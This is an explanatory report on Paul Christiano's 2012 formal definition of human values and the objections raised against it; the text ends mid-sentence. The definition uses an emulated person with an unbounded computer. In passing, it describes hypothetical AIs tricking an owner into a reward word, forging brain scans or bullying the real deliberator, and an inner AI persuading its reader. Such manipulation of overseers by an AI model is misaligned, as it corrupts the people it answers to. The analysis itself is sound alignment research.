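# Unlimited computing power for simulated deliberators in formal definitions of human values

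## Defining values by what a simulated person would conclude

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. A small group of proposals in the field defines an AI's goal as whatever an imagined person would conclude after thinking for a very long time under good conditions. Several of the proposals also give this person a computer with no limit on time or memory. The person and the computer are parts of a definition, so nobody has to simulate the person or build the computer, and most of the disputes about these proposals depend on that fact. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a detailed version in 2012, with a simulated person and an unlimited computer. Later designs, some of them his own, replaced the computer with something else or dropped it.

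### Why the goal is hard to write down

If people instead wrote the goal out in full, a powerful AI would pursue it as written, even where they had left something out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of an AI trained to make humans smile, which might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces because that would satisfy the goal as written.

A more carefully worded definition tends to leave a different gap. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of alignment ideas, describes a hypothetical designer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of minimal learning programs, all receiving high rewards. After correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after further correction, a person living in a perfect simulation. The designer then explains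 that friendships ought to be with real people, and the AI needs to know what makes a friendship good. Each answer adds a fact that nobody could have derived from the earlier ones.

The article claims that human values in general contain a great many such facts, with no short rule that generates them. It cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and says a page of code is unlikely to capture the list. Even a nearly complete description may be worth very little. In the article's hypothetical example, someone writes 950 of the 1,000 bytes needed to describe a good life but omits the requirement that a conscious being live it. Arbital acknowledges that nobody can settle the general claim for certain without first settling what values are. But a commenter on the same page pointed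 out that the practical case requires much less. People have a reason to look for another method unless they are sure enough of what they want to commit permanently to one concrete specification.

Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is such a method. Its users specify an AI's goal by describing a process that would work out the right values, instead of listing the values. Christiano put the idea in one line in a post titled *Indirect decision theory*, which Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* page reproduces. Let *w* be a possible world, meaning a complete way that things could go. Then define

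*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

*U* is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a number. The definition is short because the word "I" refers to a person whose brain already holds the facts that make up their values, or what it takes to arrive at them, so the author never has to list them. An AI with this goal doesn't have to wait for the reflection to finish. It can act on its best guess about the verdict, and we can already be fairly confident that no decent process of reflection would favour the smiley faces.

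The informal ancestor of these proposals is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from Yudkowsky's 2004 essay of that name. Yudkowsky starts from a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense, Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. CEV extends this idea to all of humankind and to much harder questions. The AI would act where people's wishes would agree "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which counts CEV among the early versions of indirect normativity, does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint for such a process to find. Yudkowsky allowed for disagreement and unpredictability, but he did not supply the procedure that leads from Fred's brain to Fred's improved wishes.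 He called it the "dynamic" and described its contents as "something complicated".

### What a formal version has to specify

A formal proposal has to replace "something complicated" with mathematics. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that nobody can simply instruct an AI to compute what is right, because "right" is a word, and the AI needs a question that has a computable answer. It says CEV's own vocabulary has the same problem, since "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are themselves complicated and value-laden. It suggests first building an AI that learns what people mean, and then explaining CEV to it.

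Formal proposals instead require every part of the goal to be a mathematical object, such as a number, a function or a program, so that the content of the goal never depends on how an AI interprets an English phrase. To formalize the goal "whatever Alice would conclude if she thought about it for a hundred years in a quiet room", for example, the designer needs a program that represents Alice and an exact description of the sights and sounds it receives as input at each moment. If Alice has tools, the designer must specify what each tool returns for every possible use. The designer must also define "conclude" by specifying which marks on which page count as her conclusion, and what the goal is if she never writes one. Below, "the deliberator" means Alice, and "the hypothetical deliberation" means the whole imagined arrangement of person, surroundings and tools.

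The program that stands for Alice is an emulation, meaning that it reproduces a particular person's thinking and behaviour. When it receives the words Alice would have heard, it produces the reply she would have given. Nobody has yet emulated a human being. A good emulation would copy Alice's ignorance and bad temper along with her values, which critics have treated as a drawback. Its advantage is that the designer no longer has to define "knowing more" or "thinking longer", because the definition only has to give the emulated Alice the opportunity to do these things herself by reading, calculating and arguing.

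Christiano announced his definition in a LessWrong post, *formalizing value extrapolation*. The definition places an emulation of a human in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and adopts whatever values the emulation eventually settles on. People who feel pressed for time can thereby leave the philosophy to someone "on a more relaxed schedule". He did not recommend building an AI with this goal, but he valued the definition's precision because it lets critics state exactly what is wrong with it. In the full write-up, *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) wrote that he did not think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. As far as he knew, though, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

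The AI that pursues the goal is outside the hypothetical deliberation. Participants in the LessWrong discussion called it the "outer AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and this report calls it the "outer AI". It runs on real hardware and must act in our world. The deliberation fixes a utility value, the single number that measures how well things go, and the outer AI tries to make that number high. The deliberator does not advise the outer AI, and the two need not exchange messages.

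### Defining a number without computing it

One participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* objected to handing the problem to "a bunch of nonexistent human-simulations running on nonexistent hardware", and thought the plan made sense only for a team that already had enormous computing power. The participant confused defining a quantity with computing it.

Nobody has calculated the digit of pi in decimal place 10^100. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports a record of 314 trillion digits, which took a single server nearly 110 days. At that pace, reaching the 10^100th digit would take around 10^85 years, and it would actually take longer because the work per digit grows as the calculation goes on. Yet the digit is definite. It is one of the ten numerals, it is the same for everybody, and a short program would print it if left running long enough. People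 can also reason about the digit now and act sensibly on it, even though nobody will ever work it out. For example, they can tell that twice the digit is an even number, and that anyone offered an even-money bet that the digit is a 7 should turn it down.

Another participant answered the hardware objection along these lines. An AI whose goal is to follow the output of some program doesn't have to run the program. It only has to reason about what the program would probably output, and it could start doing that on weak hardware. This is correct about what the definition requires, but whether a real AI could reason well enough about centuries of someone's thought is a separate and harder question. Pi is an imperfect guide to that question because people predict one another's conclusions every day, with some success, while no known shortcut makes a far-off digit of pi any more likely to be a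 7 than a 3. The stakes also differ, since a wrong guess about the digit loses a small bet and a wrong guess about human values could do much more harm.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that it is impossible to specify a mathematically complete utility function, because no physically realisable computer could map and evaluate every possibility. This is a good argument against specifying the function by listing a score for each possible world. But a definition can specify a function without listing its values. For example, "the *n*th digit of pi" assigns a digit to every whole number *n*.

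### A computer with no limits

The hypothetical person in the definition can use a hypothetical computer with unlimited power. This unbounded computer is an idealised machine that runs any ordinary program for any finite number of steps, with any finite amount of memory. One participant in the 2012 discussion worried that describing the machine exactly would be as hard as designing a safe superintelligence, since it might manipulate the person who consulted it. The reply was that the definition needs only the input and output behaviour of an idealised computer running a simple program. Either the standard mathematical description of a Turing machine or a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would be enough. Such a machine has no aims or opinions of its own, and it could run a dangerous program only if the person wrote or found one.

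An unbounded computer differs in kind from a very fast real one. Every real machine has some number of steps that it will never reach, so its users have to look for clever methods. With an unbounded computer, they could solve any problem with finitely many possibilities by trying them all. It would return digit 10^100 of pi, and it would play perfect chess by checking every possible game. The simulated person need not even wait, because the definition only specifies which output goes with which program and can put the answer on the person's screen a moment after the request.

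The computer can run for any finite number of steps, but that is still a real restriction. Suppose the deliberator writes a program that searches the digits of pi for an unbroken run of 10^100 sevens and stops when it finds one. The unbounded computer will find the run if it exists. Otherwise, the program will run forever, and the computer will never report that the search is hopeless.

A halting oracle is an imaginary device, more powerful than an unbounded computer, that determines whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this for all programs. If one could, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and does the reverse of the result, looping forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "loops". The first program's answer about the second would therefore be wrong. More memory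 and time do not help, so even an unbounded computer is not a halting oracle. But whether a given program stops is a definite fact, so a definition can legitimately refer to an oracle. One participant in the 2012 discussion proposed giving the deliberator access to one, while granting that this would make it harder for the outer AI to reason about its goal.

Computing power in a definition doesn't have to be built, so "unlimited memory" is no harder to write than "one gigabyte". Christiano remarks in *Indirect decision theory* that a process of reflection that judges an AI's actions has to be as wise as the AI, and an unaided person in a quiet room may well not be. This is at least a rough reason to give the person a lot of computing power, though copies of the person could supply the extra thought instead, as in the scheme called HCH. If an unlimited machine has a drawback, it must come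 from what someone might do when alone with it, or from how much harder the result becomes for the outer AI to predict.

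## Christiano's 2012 definition: a simulated person with an unlimited computer

Christiano published his definition on his blog, Ordinary Ideas, on 21 April 2012. It has three parts, H, T and U. H is a mathematical model of one particular person. T is a terminal through which H can use an unbounded computer. U is the number that H ends up with after using T for as long as H likes. An AI with this definition as its goal would try to make U high.

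H and T take turns. The terminal shows H some text, H responds with keystrokes, the computer runs whatever program the keystrokes spell out, and the result goes on the screen for H to read. One way to write this down is to let *x*₁ stand for the opening text and to set

*y*ₙ = H(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) and *x*ₙ₊₁ = T(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ).

What H types depends on everything H has read so far, and what H reads next depends on everything H has typed. If the designer reserves a command such as "my final answer is", U is the number that follows the first use of that command. H, T and the opening text together determine U, even though nobody knows its value.

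### H, the person

Christiano defined the emulation, H, as the simplest mathematical model that accounts for all the data recorded from a person. The designers choose a volunteer and use brain scanners and other instruments to collect gigabytes of data about the person's inputs and outputs. Searching for the model would be hopeless in practice, but a definition can refer to it even if nobody finds it.

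The usual measure of "simplest" here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. For example, one program could reproduce a file of the first ten thousand square numbers by listing them all, and another could do it by multiplying each whole number by itself. The second program is far shorter, and it also gives the right answer for the 10,001st square number. The hope for H is similar. A program could match the recording of Alice (the deliberator from the earlier example) by listing everything she did while the scanners were on, but it would be useless on the first new question. A program that reproduces the way Alice thinks would also match the recording, and it would go on to answer new questions as she would.

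This works only if the program that thinks like Alice is shorter than the program that lists the recording, which depends on how long the recording is. The listing program is only slightly longer than the recording, so the simplest model can't be much longer than the recording either. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At one bit per synapse, a copy of the brain would take up about 12 terabytes, so a few gigabytes of data would be thousands of times too small to single out a synapse-by-synapse copy. They might still single out a good enough model, because much of the brain's wiring follows from general rules about how brains grow, and some of the rest may not affect what Alice concludes. How much data this would take is an open question. With too little, H would be only a rough model of somebody like Alice.

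A related worry is that minds are fragile, so a small mistake in the model would ruin it. Christiano replied in *What is paul-boxing?*, an online discussion named after one of the proposal's nicknames. He agreed that a slightly wrong simulation of a person would make bad predictions, but he thought this made the person easier to specify, because an observer could quickly rule out the wrong models. This is a good reply for mistakes that show up in the recording, but a weaker one for mistakes that would appear only in circumstances unlike any the scanners recorded. Centuries of thought with an unlimited computer would be unlike a few weeks in a laboratory.

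Four months before he published the definition, Christiano (2011) described in *Hazards for formal specifications* several ways the simplest model could be the wrong thing altogether. In one, the universe is deterministic and a short program can describe it. The shortest way to account for the recording may then be to run the whole universe and point to the place where Alice sat. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so a little over 300 bits are enough to specify one atom at one second. Even with many more bits for reading off what Alice did, the total could be far smaller than any direct description of her brain. But H would then be a model of the whole universe, and the designers would have no way to separate Alice from the laboratory around her, where a colleague might walk in on the third day and end the experiment.

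Another hazard is that somebody with far more computing power than we have might be simulating the same experiment. The recording inside the simulation would match the real one, so a program that points to the simulated Alice would fit the data as well as one that points to the real Alice. If the program that points to the simulated Alice is shorter, H is the simulated Alice, and whoever runs the simulation can decide what she sees after the recording ends. They would have a motive to interfere because her answer steers an AI.

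Christiano thought that a different measure of simplicity might solve one or another of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them. For example, a measure that also counts running time would penalise any program that runs a universe to predict one woman, but it would also favour quick, crude models of her over slow, accurate ones.

The designers choose whom to record, and the choice matters. One participant in the 2012 LessWrong discussion asked what would happen if the AI decided to simulate Hitler, but the AI has no say in who H is. Another said that a village fool would fail at the task, and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would not. That question is harder to answer. An unlimited computer makes up for slow arithmetic and a bad memory, but Alice needs some good sense to use it well, and nobody has measured how much.

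### T, the terminal

The computer is much easier to specify than the person, and its whole description takes about a page. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head does next. The tape has no end, which is all "unlimited memory" means here. H's keystrokes go onto an input tape, the machine follows its rules until it stops, and whatever it has written appears on H's screen.

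If the designer prefers Python, the specification leaves out the failures that occur when a real machine runs out of memory. The choice between Python and a Turing machine doesn't affect what H can compute, because each can simulate the other, but H would find Python easier to use at first.

H also needs a simulated environment. The designer can provide one with a virtual reality program that describes a single room with a terminal and converts the text on the screen into signals for H's simulated eyes. The room can be dull, because H will not have to live with the designer's choices for long.

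### Programs that never stop

A careless user of the unbounded computer, like a user of a real one, can start a program that never stops. On a real computer this is a nuisance, but in the definition T would never produce the next screen of text, H would never type anything again, and U would be undefined. Adding a rule that U is zero in such cases would not help, because U would then be zero whatever the outer AI did, and the AI would have no reason to prefer a flourishing world to a ruined one. Christiano wrote that the definition needs some care here, because such an accident would be catastrophic, and that no safety net can be complete.

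A participant in the LessWrong discussion asked why H couldn't stop an infinite loop and start again, as he could in Python. Christiano answered that people stop a program because it has taken more than a few seconds, not because they know it is in an infinite loop. The definition could include a similar but longer time limit, so that H could safely run anything that takes less than, say, a million years. H could not enforce the limit by watching the clock, because in a scheme where H and T take turns, H does not run again until T has finished.

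This protection also stops programs that Alice is supposed to run. Suppose she wants the help of a colleague, Bob, and has a recording of him like the one the designers made of her. She can look for the simplest model of him by trying every program in order of length, with a large allowance of steps for each. If the model of Bob takes up one gigabyte, the number of programs up to that length has about 2.4 billion digits. In a million years, a computer that performs a trillion steps a second would perform about 3 × 10^25 steps, which is only enough to try the programs of about ten bytes or less, even at one step per program. Christiano wanted H to be able to eventually run programs that need arbitrarily large amounts of computation, which rules out any fixed limit on the number of steps.

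A designer also can't get around the problem with a special programming language, because any language that guarantees that every program finishes must leave out some programs that do finish. Suppose such a language left none out. The designer could number its programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, then write a new program that takes a number *n*, runs program *n* on the input *n*, and adds one to the result. The new program always finishes, so it must be somewhere in the list, say in place *k*. But on the input *k* it would have to return its own answer plus one, which is impossible.

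This may matter less than it seems. The designers could require Alice to type a step limit for every program, as large as she liked. Even with a limit of 10^(10^100), the computer would be certain to return. The rule would exclude only programs that run for longer than any limit she can write down, and it is hard to think of a problem in moral philosophy that needs such a program. Christiano objects to a limit that the designers choose in advance, and his objection does not obviously apply to limits that Alice chooses as she goes.

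The halting oracle that one participant proposed would supplement the fixed limit, and each question to it would count as a single step. Although the oracle only reports whether a program stops, Alice can use it to learn what a program would print. She first asks whether her long-running program ever stops. If it does, she writes a second program that runs the first and then stops only if the first binary digit of the result is 1, and she asks the oracle whether this second program stops. She does the same for each remaining digit. She never runs the programs herself, so nothing hangs. A result of a thousand digits takes about a thousand questions, even if the program would have needed longer than the age of the universe to produce it.

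The oracle can answer questions only about ordinary programs. Alice could learn what a community of emulated people would conclude after a billion years with ordinary computers, but not what they would conclude if they also had the oracle. The participant thought that the oracle would add relatively little to the outer AI's difficulty in reasoning about U. That seems fair for most purposes, because an AI that cannot run Alice's programs has to guess at their results with or without an oracle.

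### U, the number

Alice finishes with a single number, U, rather than a list of values or a rule that scores every possible world. U takes no input, though one participant described it as a function that takes a description of the universe and returns a number between 0 and 1. Another participant suggested calling it a "utility value", because "utility function" might confuse outsiders.

An AI can act to raise U, even though U is as fixed as a digit of pi, because the number Alice enters can depend on what the AI does. Suppose she writes a program that simulates a world like ours with the outer AI in it. She watches what happens, then enters 0.9 if the people in that world flourish and 0.1 if they don't. The simulated AI and the real one run the same code on the same information, so they do the same thing. The real AI's choice therefore determines what Alice sees and which number she enters.

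An AI can take advantage of this only if it chooses as if it were deciding what its program does everywhere the program runs, including inside Alice's simulation. Updateless decision theory, which the participants often mentioned, is a theory of rational choice that works this way. The simulations don't nest endlessly, because only Alice simulates anybody, while the AI just makes a guess about her and acts on it.

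Because Alice enters only a single number, she can decide for herself what a "world" is and how to describe one, after as much thought as she likes. If she had to hand over a function that scores worlds, the designers would have to make these decisions beforehand, and she could not correct any mistakes they made. She doesn't even have to finish a theory of human values. Christiano hoped that the number would let her control the AI's behaviour in detail, for instance by encouraging it to replace itself thoroughly with a different sort of agent. Alice could work out a much better design for an AI, then enter a high number only if the outer AI had turned itself into that. She could also watch how the AI reasoned about her before deciding what to enter, although studying it so closely might expose her to its influence.

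One participant thought the approach could not be right. He expected that nobody could make a self-contained map of the world inside a definition, because the process has to include making observations. He also doubted that a real number could express everything that matters when comparing outcomes. The point about observations has at least a partial answer, since a simulated AI makes observations in its simulated world. Alice could run it in many possible worlds and judge how it behaves across all of them, but she would then have to decide how much weight to give each one. The outer AI has a similar problem, because it needs some probabilities before it can act. Someone suggested that it could take these from the deliberator too, but the reply was that it would still need starting assumptions good enough to last until the deliberation could correct them.

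Alice needs the real number only to rank the things the AI might do. She could think in whatever terms she likes and turn her verdict into a number at the end. But if she came to believe that some outcomes can't be compared, she would still have to compare them to give a number.

### Why the person gets a computer

In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter discussed the example of a person who has a hundred years to think about a moral question. He said that a prisoner in a box might go mad after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the example was "not quite right" because it left out the computer. A person with unlimited computing power would probably create an extremely pleasant place to work early on, as well as a community to work with.

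Neither is possible with just a screen and a keyboard, and Christiano did not spell out the steps in that reply. But a person with a working emulation of herself could do it fairly directly. Alice, for example, could write a program that describes a house by the sea, puts a copy of her in it, and returns whatever the copy writes. The copy could spend ten years there, and Alice would get the results in her dull room a moment later. She would not have to endure a hundred years in a box, and might need only a few months there.

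Christiano mentioned several sources for the community. Alice could use more copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. To reconstruct people, she would simulate candidate laws of physics from candidate starting points until she found a planet with human beings, then copy some of them. This would take an enormous amount of computation, which the definition allows her. Another participant doubted that any moral person would run simulations with so much suffering in them.

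The community matters because the designers, who are short of time, leave almost all of the philosophy to Alice and her colleagues. This includes questions that most proposals have to answer at the start, such as whether moral claims can be true or false. A later commenter said he liked the definition for being more agnostic on this point than a newer design.

The same reasoning answers an objection about the future. H is a model of somebody alive today, and one participant asked what would happen when human beings had changed themselves into something very different. He was told that H is only where the process starts, and that Alice can use the computer to simulate the sorts of minds people might turn into and consult them. He replied that if the AI merely reasons about these simulations and nobody runs them, U must grow more and more out of date. The AI's estimate of U might become outdated,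 but U itself doesn't, because it already includes whatever Alice would learn from those future minds.

Some of this would not need an unlimited machine. A thousand emulated people thinking for a thousand years would use a large but finite number of steps, and the designers could write a high enough limit into the definition. But no computer that obeys the laws of physics could carry out the search for Bob. The designers also can't foresee what methods Alice will invent, so any limit they picked might be too low.

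### An illustration: Alice at the terminal

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the designers have stored these files on the computer: the recording of Alice, recordings of a few dozen other volunteers, the full definition of U, the outer AI's program, and a large library.

In her first hour, Alice reads a note on the screen that explains what the terminal does and what her final number is for. She tests the terminal by asking for the factors of a thousand-digit number, using a program that tries every possible divisor. The answer is there when she looks up, and she checks it by multiplying the factors together. A physical computer would still have been running the program after the last stars had burned out, so she concludes that she is the simulated Alice and that the real one has gone home. Christiano predicted that a person would quickly work this out, and that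 it might change her views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. Before she tries anything else, Alice writes a small program that makes her type a step limit every time she runs something.

By the evening she has started a search for the simplest program that fits her recording. She can't be certain that the result is the simplest, because a shorter program might have fitted if she had let it run for longer, so she talks to the program she found. It remembers her grandmother's kitchen and makes the same joke about the wallpaper that she was about to make. She writes a description of a cottage with a garden and a good desk, puts the copy there for a week, and asks for a letter at the end. The letter says that the work went well but the tea tastes of nothing, so she fixes the tea.

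Over the first year, she moves from single copies to groups. A typical run has a thousand copies working for a hundred years, or 100,000 years of human work, and the results come back as soon as she presses the key. Her reading speed is now the limit, so she asks for reports of no more than thirty pages. She also worries that a thousand Alices share the same blind spots, and that a century in the cottage might change what they care about, so she starts twenty groups from slightly different instructions and compares their conclusions. She provisionally accepts a result if all twenty agree, and otherwise sends the question back with the other side's arguments. She also adds emulations of the other volunteers, several of whom think her whole approach to ethics is mistaken.

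In the later stages, Alice does very little herself. The community has built institutions for checking its work, and it has reconstructed people from many simulated histories so that its members do not all come from one laboratory's volunteers. It also understands the outer AI's program far better than the people who wrote it did. Eventually it sends Alice a scoring program, with a short explanation and a long one. The scoring program examines what the outer AI does across a wide range of possible worlds and prints a number between 0 and 1. Alice spends a month asking separate groups to find fault with it. Then she runs it, types the command for a final answer, and enters the number it printed.

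In the story, much depends on the first few days, when Alice has nobody to check her work. A bad step limit or a subtle fault in an emulation would affect everything that came later.

### Bostrom's version and Christiano's later view

Bostrom described the proposal in chapter 12 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a box of two recent ideas that he labelled "half-baked". The proposal first requires mathematically precise specifications of a particular human brain and of a virtual environment containing an idealised computer with arbitrarily large amounts of memory and processing power. U is then defined as the output that the brain would produce after interacting with the environment. Bostrom imagines the person running astronomical numbers of copies of herself to help with the analysis or to find a better way of doing it. *Superintelligence 21*, a post for an online reading group on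 the book, describes the AI's values as whatever a specific virtual human would report as his value function, given a large amount of computing power and the ability to copy himself.

Both descriptions have the person produce a utility function, which scores different worlds, whereas Christiano's person produces a single number. Bostrom's version is easier to follow, because nobody has to explain how an AI could influence a fixed number. But it again requires deciding in advance what the function should apply to.

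Bostrom treats U as something for a value learner to learn about. A value learner is an AI that begins uncertain about its goal and treats what it observes as evidence of what the goal is. *Superintelligence 21* contrasts this with a machine whose goal is to hear its owner say "friendly". That machine would gain by tricking its owner into saying the word, but a value learner would not, since the trick would only make the owner's words less reliable evidence. Similarly, Alice's recording enters the definition as fixed numbers, so an AI that later forged her brain scans or bullied the living Alice would not change U and would only damage a good source of information about it.

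Bostrom thought the "key innovation" was the treatment of the brain, which would let designers define an emulation from data long before anyone could build one. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano later separated the proposal into two ideas. The first was to put a human in a box and define a model of them as the simplest one that fits their observed behaviour. He said that newer approaches had mostly superseded this idea and that the box had never really been necessary. The second, which he called "explicit" extrapolation, was to find out what a person values by asking what they would actually do in a favourable environment. He thought this idea was probably more important, though less colourful. He seems to be right, because designers with a working emulation would no longer need the simplest-model method but would still have to decide what surroundings and tools to give the emulation.

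Christiano had advised from the start against running an AI on the definition, and in the later discussion he went further. He said that people shouldn't specify values through a definition of a human mind or through language. They should use such descriptions only to point to an instruction like "do whatever it is that people want", which would lead an AI to ask people when the time came. A mistake in the description would then do less damage, because the details would come from the people. He allowed that the asking could still happen in a hypothetical simulation.

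By the time of the reading group, Christiano had also proposed a kind of AI with no such goal. *Superintelligence 21* quotes his example of an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. This still relies on hypothetical deliberation, but only about Arthur's next action, not about what the whole future should look like. Christiano expected this approach to be easier to define and more tolerant of errors than a goal.

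## Objections to what the deliberator could do with the computer

Alice's story ends well because she stays sane, keeps her sense of purpose, and no program she runs gains control over her. Participants in the 2012 LessWrong discussion described several ways the deliberation could fail, and Christiano later added another. No one would experience these failures, since the deliberation is only part of a definition. But if Alice would have gone wrong, U is the wrong number, and the outer AI still works to raise it.

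### Years alone in a room

The commenter who compared the deliberator to a prisoner worried about loneliness, and also objected that designers can't simply cut out the parts of a brain that produce boredom and resentment. Entertainment might distract the prisoner from the question or change his values. If the simulation stopped as soon as he answered, he might spend his time thinking about his death instead of the question.

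Madness would do less damage than spite. Suppose the outer AI thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice goes mad and enters 0.5 whatever the AI does. Otherwise she stays well, and enters 0.9 if people flourish and 0.1 if they don't. The expected values of U are

flourishing: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66
ruin: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

The AI still prefers flourishing, because the mad Alice adds the same amount to both lines. If she were instead spiteful, and entered 0.1 if people flourish and 0.9 if they don't, the totals would be 0.42 and 0.58, and the AI would prefer ruin. So the definition can still work if there is a fair chance that Alice goes mad, as long as the AI never becomes certain of it, but it fails if there is a large chance that she turns against us.

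Christiano answered that Alice can use the computer to make herself comfortable and to create colleagues. Another participant thought this only replaced one difficulty with another. Alice would have to create emulations of people and organise them into a productive society. She would also have to prevent value drift, meaning gradual changes in what people care about that they would have rejected at the start, both in the society and in herself. The participant called this "far too hard for one person".

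Unlike the founder of a real society, Alice can start again. She can save a copy of herself from the start and, years later, show that copy what the community has become. If the copy is horrified, Alice can go back a century and try different rules, though she may be unwilling to do that to the people involved. But the copy can't follow in a day an argument that took a thousand people a hundred years, and a clever community could persuade the copy to approve. Alice also can't treat every surprise as drift, because the deliberation is meant to reach conclusions she didn't start with.

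The risk of error depends heavily on how many generations the work passes through. If each generation has a 1% chance of going wrong in a way that the next can't detect, a chain of a hundred generations comes through intact about 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, the chain comes through intact about 99% of the time. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, because nobody has founded a society of emulations. Christiano's reply addresses the loneliness, but the proposal still has a gap at the founding of the community, when Alice has no one to check her.

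### Pleasure, delay and early choices

Complete control over one's surroundings also brings temptation. One commenter thought the deliberator could easily start wireheading, which means stimulating one's own pleasure directly instead of doing anything else. This could begin innocently, with an attractive companion for Alice, and get worse. She would also have a strong incentive to put the task off indefinitely.

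Delay alone does no harm, because the outer AI never waits for Alice, but there is a danger that she never enters a number. A designer could guard against this by defining U as the last number she saved before her billionth turn at the terminal, which gives her about 300 years at one turn every ten seconds. This rule limits how much Alice types but not how many steps her programs run, so it avoids Christiano's objection to a fixed limit on computation. It doesn't help if a program never finishes, or if she loses interest before saving anything sensible.

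The same commenter expected the process to be chaotic, meaning that small early decisions could have large effects later. Alice has to design her surroundings from scratch, and her first choices affect who she is when she makes the next ones. He compared the possible effect on her character to that of an untested psychedelic drug.

The twenty groups in Alice's story partly test whether early choices affect the outcome. If the groups start from different instructions and reach the same conclusion, the early choices probably didn't matter. If they disagree, Alice has to decide which to believe after the early choices have already affected her. The commenter allowed that the outcome might still be "good enough", and suggested that, under ideal conditions, people could check whether such a goal behaves sensibly. Designers could at least give a few dozen volunteers a month in a quiet room, vary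 the instructions slightly, and see how much their conclusions differ. They would learn something about sensitivity to the instructions but very little about temptation, since no real room has a computer like Alice's.

### Finding out that she is hypothetical

Christiano granted that Alice's moral views might change once she worked out that she was hypothetical, and he didn't offer a remedy.

The change looks legitimate in one respect, because Alice has learned something true, and learning true things is part of the deliberation's purpose. But this fact is about her own position and gives her a stake that the real Alice doesn't have. Most people would want another judge if the first one discovered halfway through a trial that she owned the disputed house. Alice might decide that simulated people count as much as people outside the simulation, or she might decide that nothing in her world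 counts and stop taking care over it.

The designers can't hide from the deliberator that she is in a simulation. With a laptop, she could spend years in the simulated room without finding proof that it wasn't real, but with unlimited computing power she would find out the first time she set the computer a hard problem. The designers can tell her in advance and choose someone who has already thought about being simulated, but this only partly answers the objection.

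### Worlds with suffering in them

The simulated histories from which Alice might reconstruct people would contain famines, wars and many painful deaths. The participant who doubted that a moral person would run them said that we needn't mind this suffering, because nobody actually runs the simulations, but that Alice has to, because the people in her simulations are exactly as real as she is.

The difficulty also applies to simulating ordinary colleagues. To find a model of Bob, Alice tries every program up to a gigabyte in length, and some of those programs almost certainly simulate worlds whose inhabitants suffer. If she refuses to create suffering, she can't run the search, and without it she has neither Bob nor any copies of herself. Her conscience is part of why she is a good choice for the job, but it would stop her from doing the job in the way Christiano expected.

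Designers could repair much of this. The definition already refers to H, so they could add a command to T that puts a question to a fresh copy of H, and similar commands for the other volunteers. Alice could then consult her colleagues without having to search for them. She could continue her work without the people from other histories, though she would lose some variety of opinion.

### Whose interests the number serves

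In 2012, a participant asked what would happen if egoism is the right morality, or if people's real values are at least partly selfish. The participant expected that the simulated people would eventually realise this and direct the outer AI to value them instead of us.

The trouble comes from words such as "I" and "here", which philosophers call indexicals because their reference depends on who uses them. The real Alice's desire to be happy is about the woman in the laboratory, but an exact copy of that desire in H is about the simulated Alice. The participant thought such references would also be hard to get right in CEV and other kinds of indirect normativity.

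The discussion also produced a description of the proposal as an acausal trade, an exchange between parties who can't communicate and who rely on predictions of each other. The outer AI can act in our world but cares only about a number that comes out of the simulation, while the simulated people care about our world but can't act in it. So the AI makes our world good, and they enter a high number in return. The risk is that the simulated people will stop caring about our world, and the trade will then no longer be good for us.

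It isn't obvious, though, what a selfish Alice would want from the outer AI, since she already has any house, any company and any length of life she can describe. The AI could add only physical existence, by building machines that actually run her community. She would want that only if she had decided that hypothetical happiness counts for less than real happiness. An impartial Alice might want it too, and might give her community most of our resources, because a trillion simulated people would outnumber the living by more than a hundred to one. Another commenter shared this worry about numbers, but also disliked the alternative of valuing people differently just because some of them are in a machine.

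To guard against selfishness, the designers can choose a generous deliberator and explain in the opening note whom the number is for. Families rely on similar precautions when they appoint a trustee, who also has selfish wishes but usually doesn't act on them when managing the money. Unlike a trustee, however, the deliberator could have centuries to reconsider the arrangement.

### A dangerous AI inside the deliberation

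Alice might build an AI that takes the decision away from her. On physical hardware this would require clever methods to make up for limited computing power, but Alice doesn't need them. She could write a page of code that simulates what every control program up to 1,000 bits long (about 10^301 programs) would achieve and keeps the best. That program might be far better than she is at achieving its goal, including by persuading whoever reads its output.

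Participants in 2012 treated the risk of the deliberator running a dangerous AI as a matter of ordinary caution, in that she shouldn't run one until she knows how to do so safely. She has better conditions for learning this than any real laboratory, because she has no competitors and no deadline. But she has to recognise that an AI is dangerous before she runs it.

### Agents inside a search over all programs

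Alice could avoid building an AI on purpose and still end up running one. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that this can happen to anyone who makes predictions by searching through all possible programs. The idealised version of such a search uses the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives a string of symbols *x* the weight

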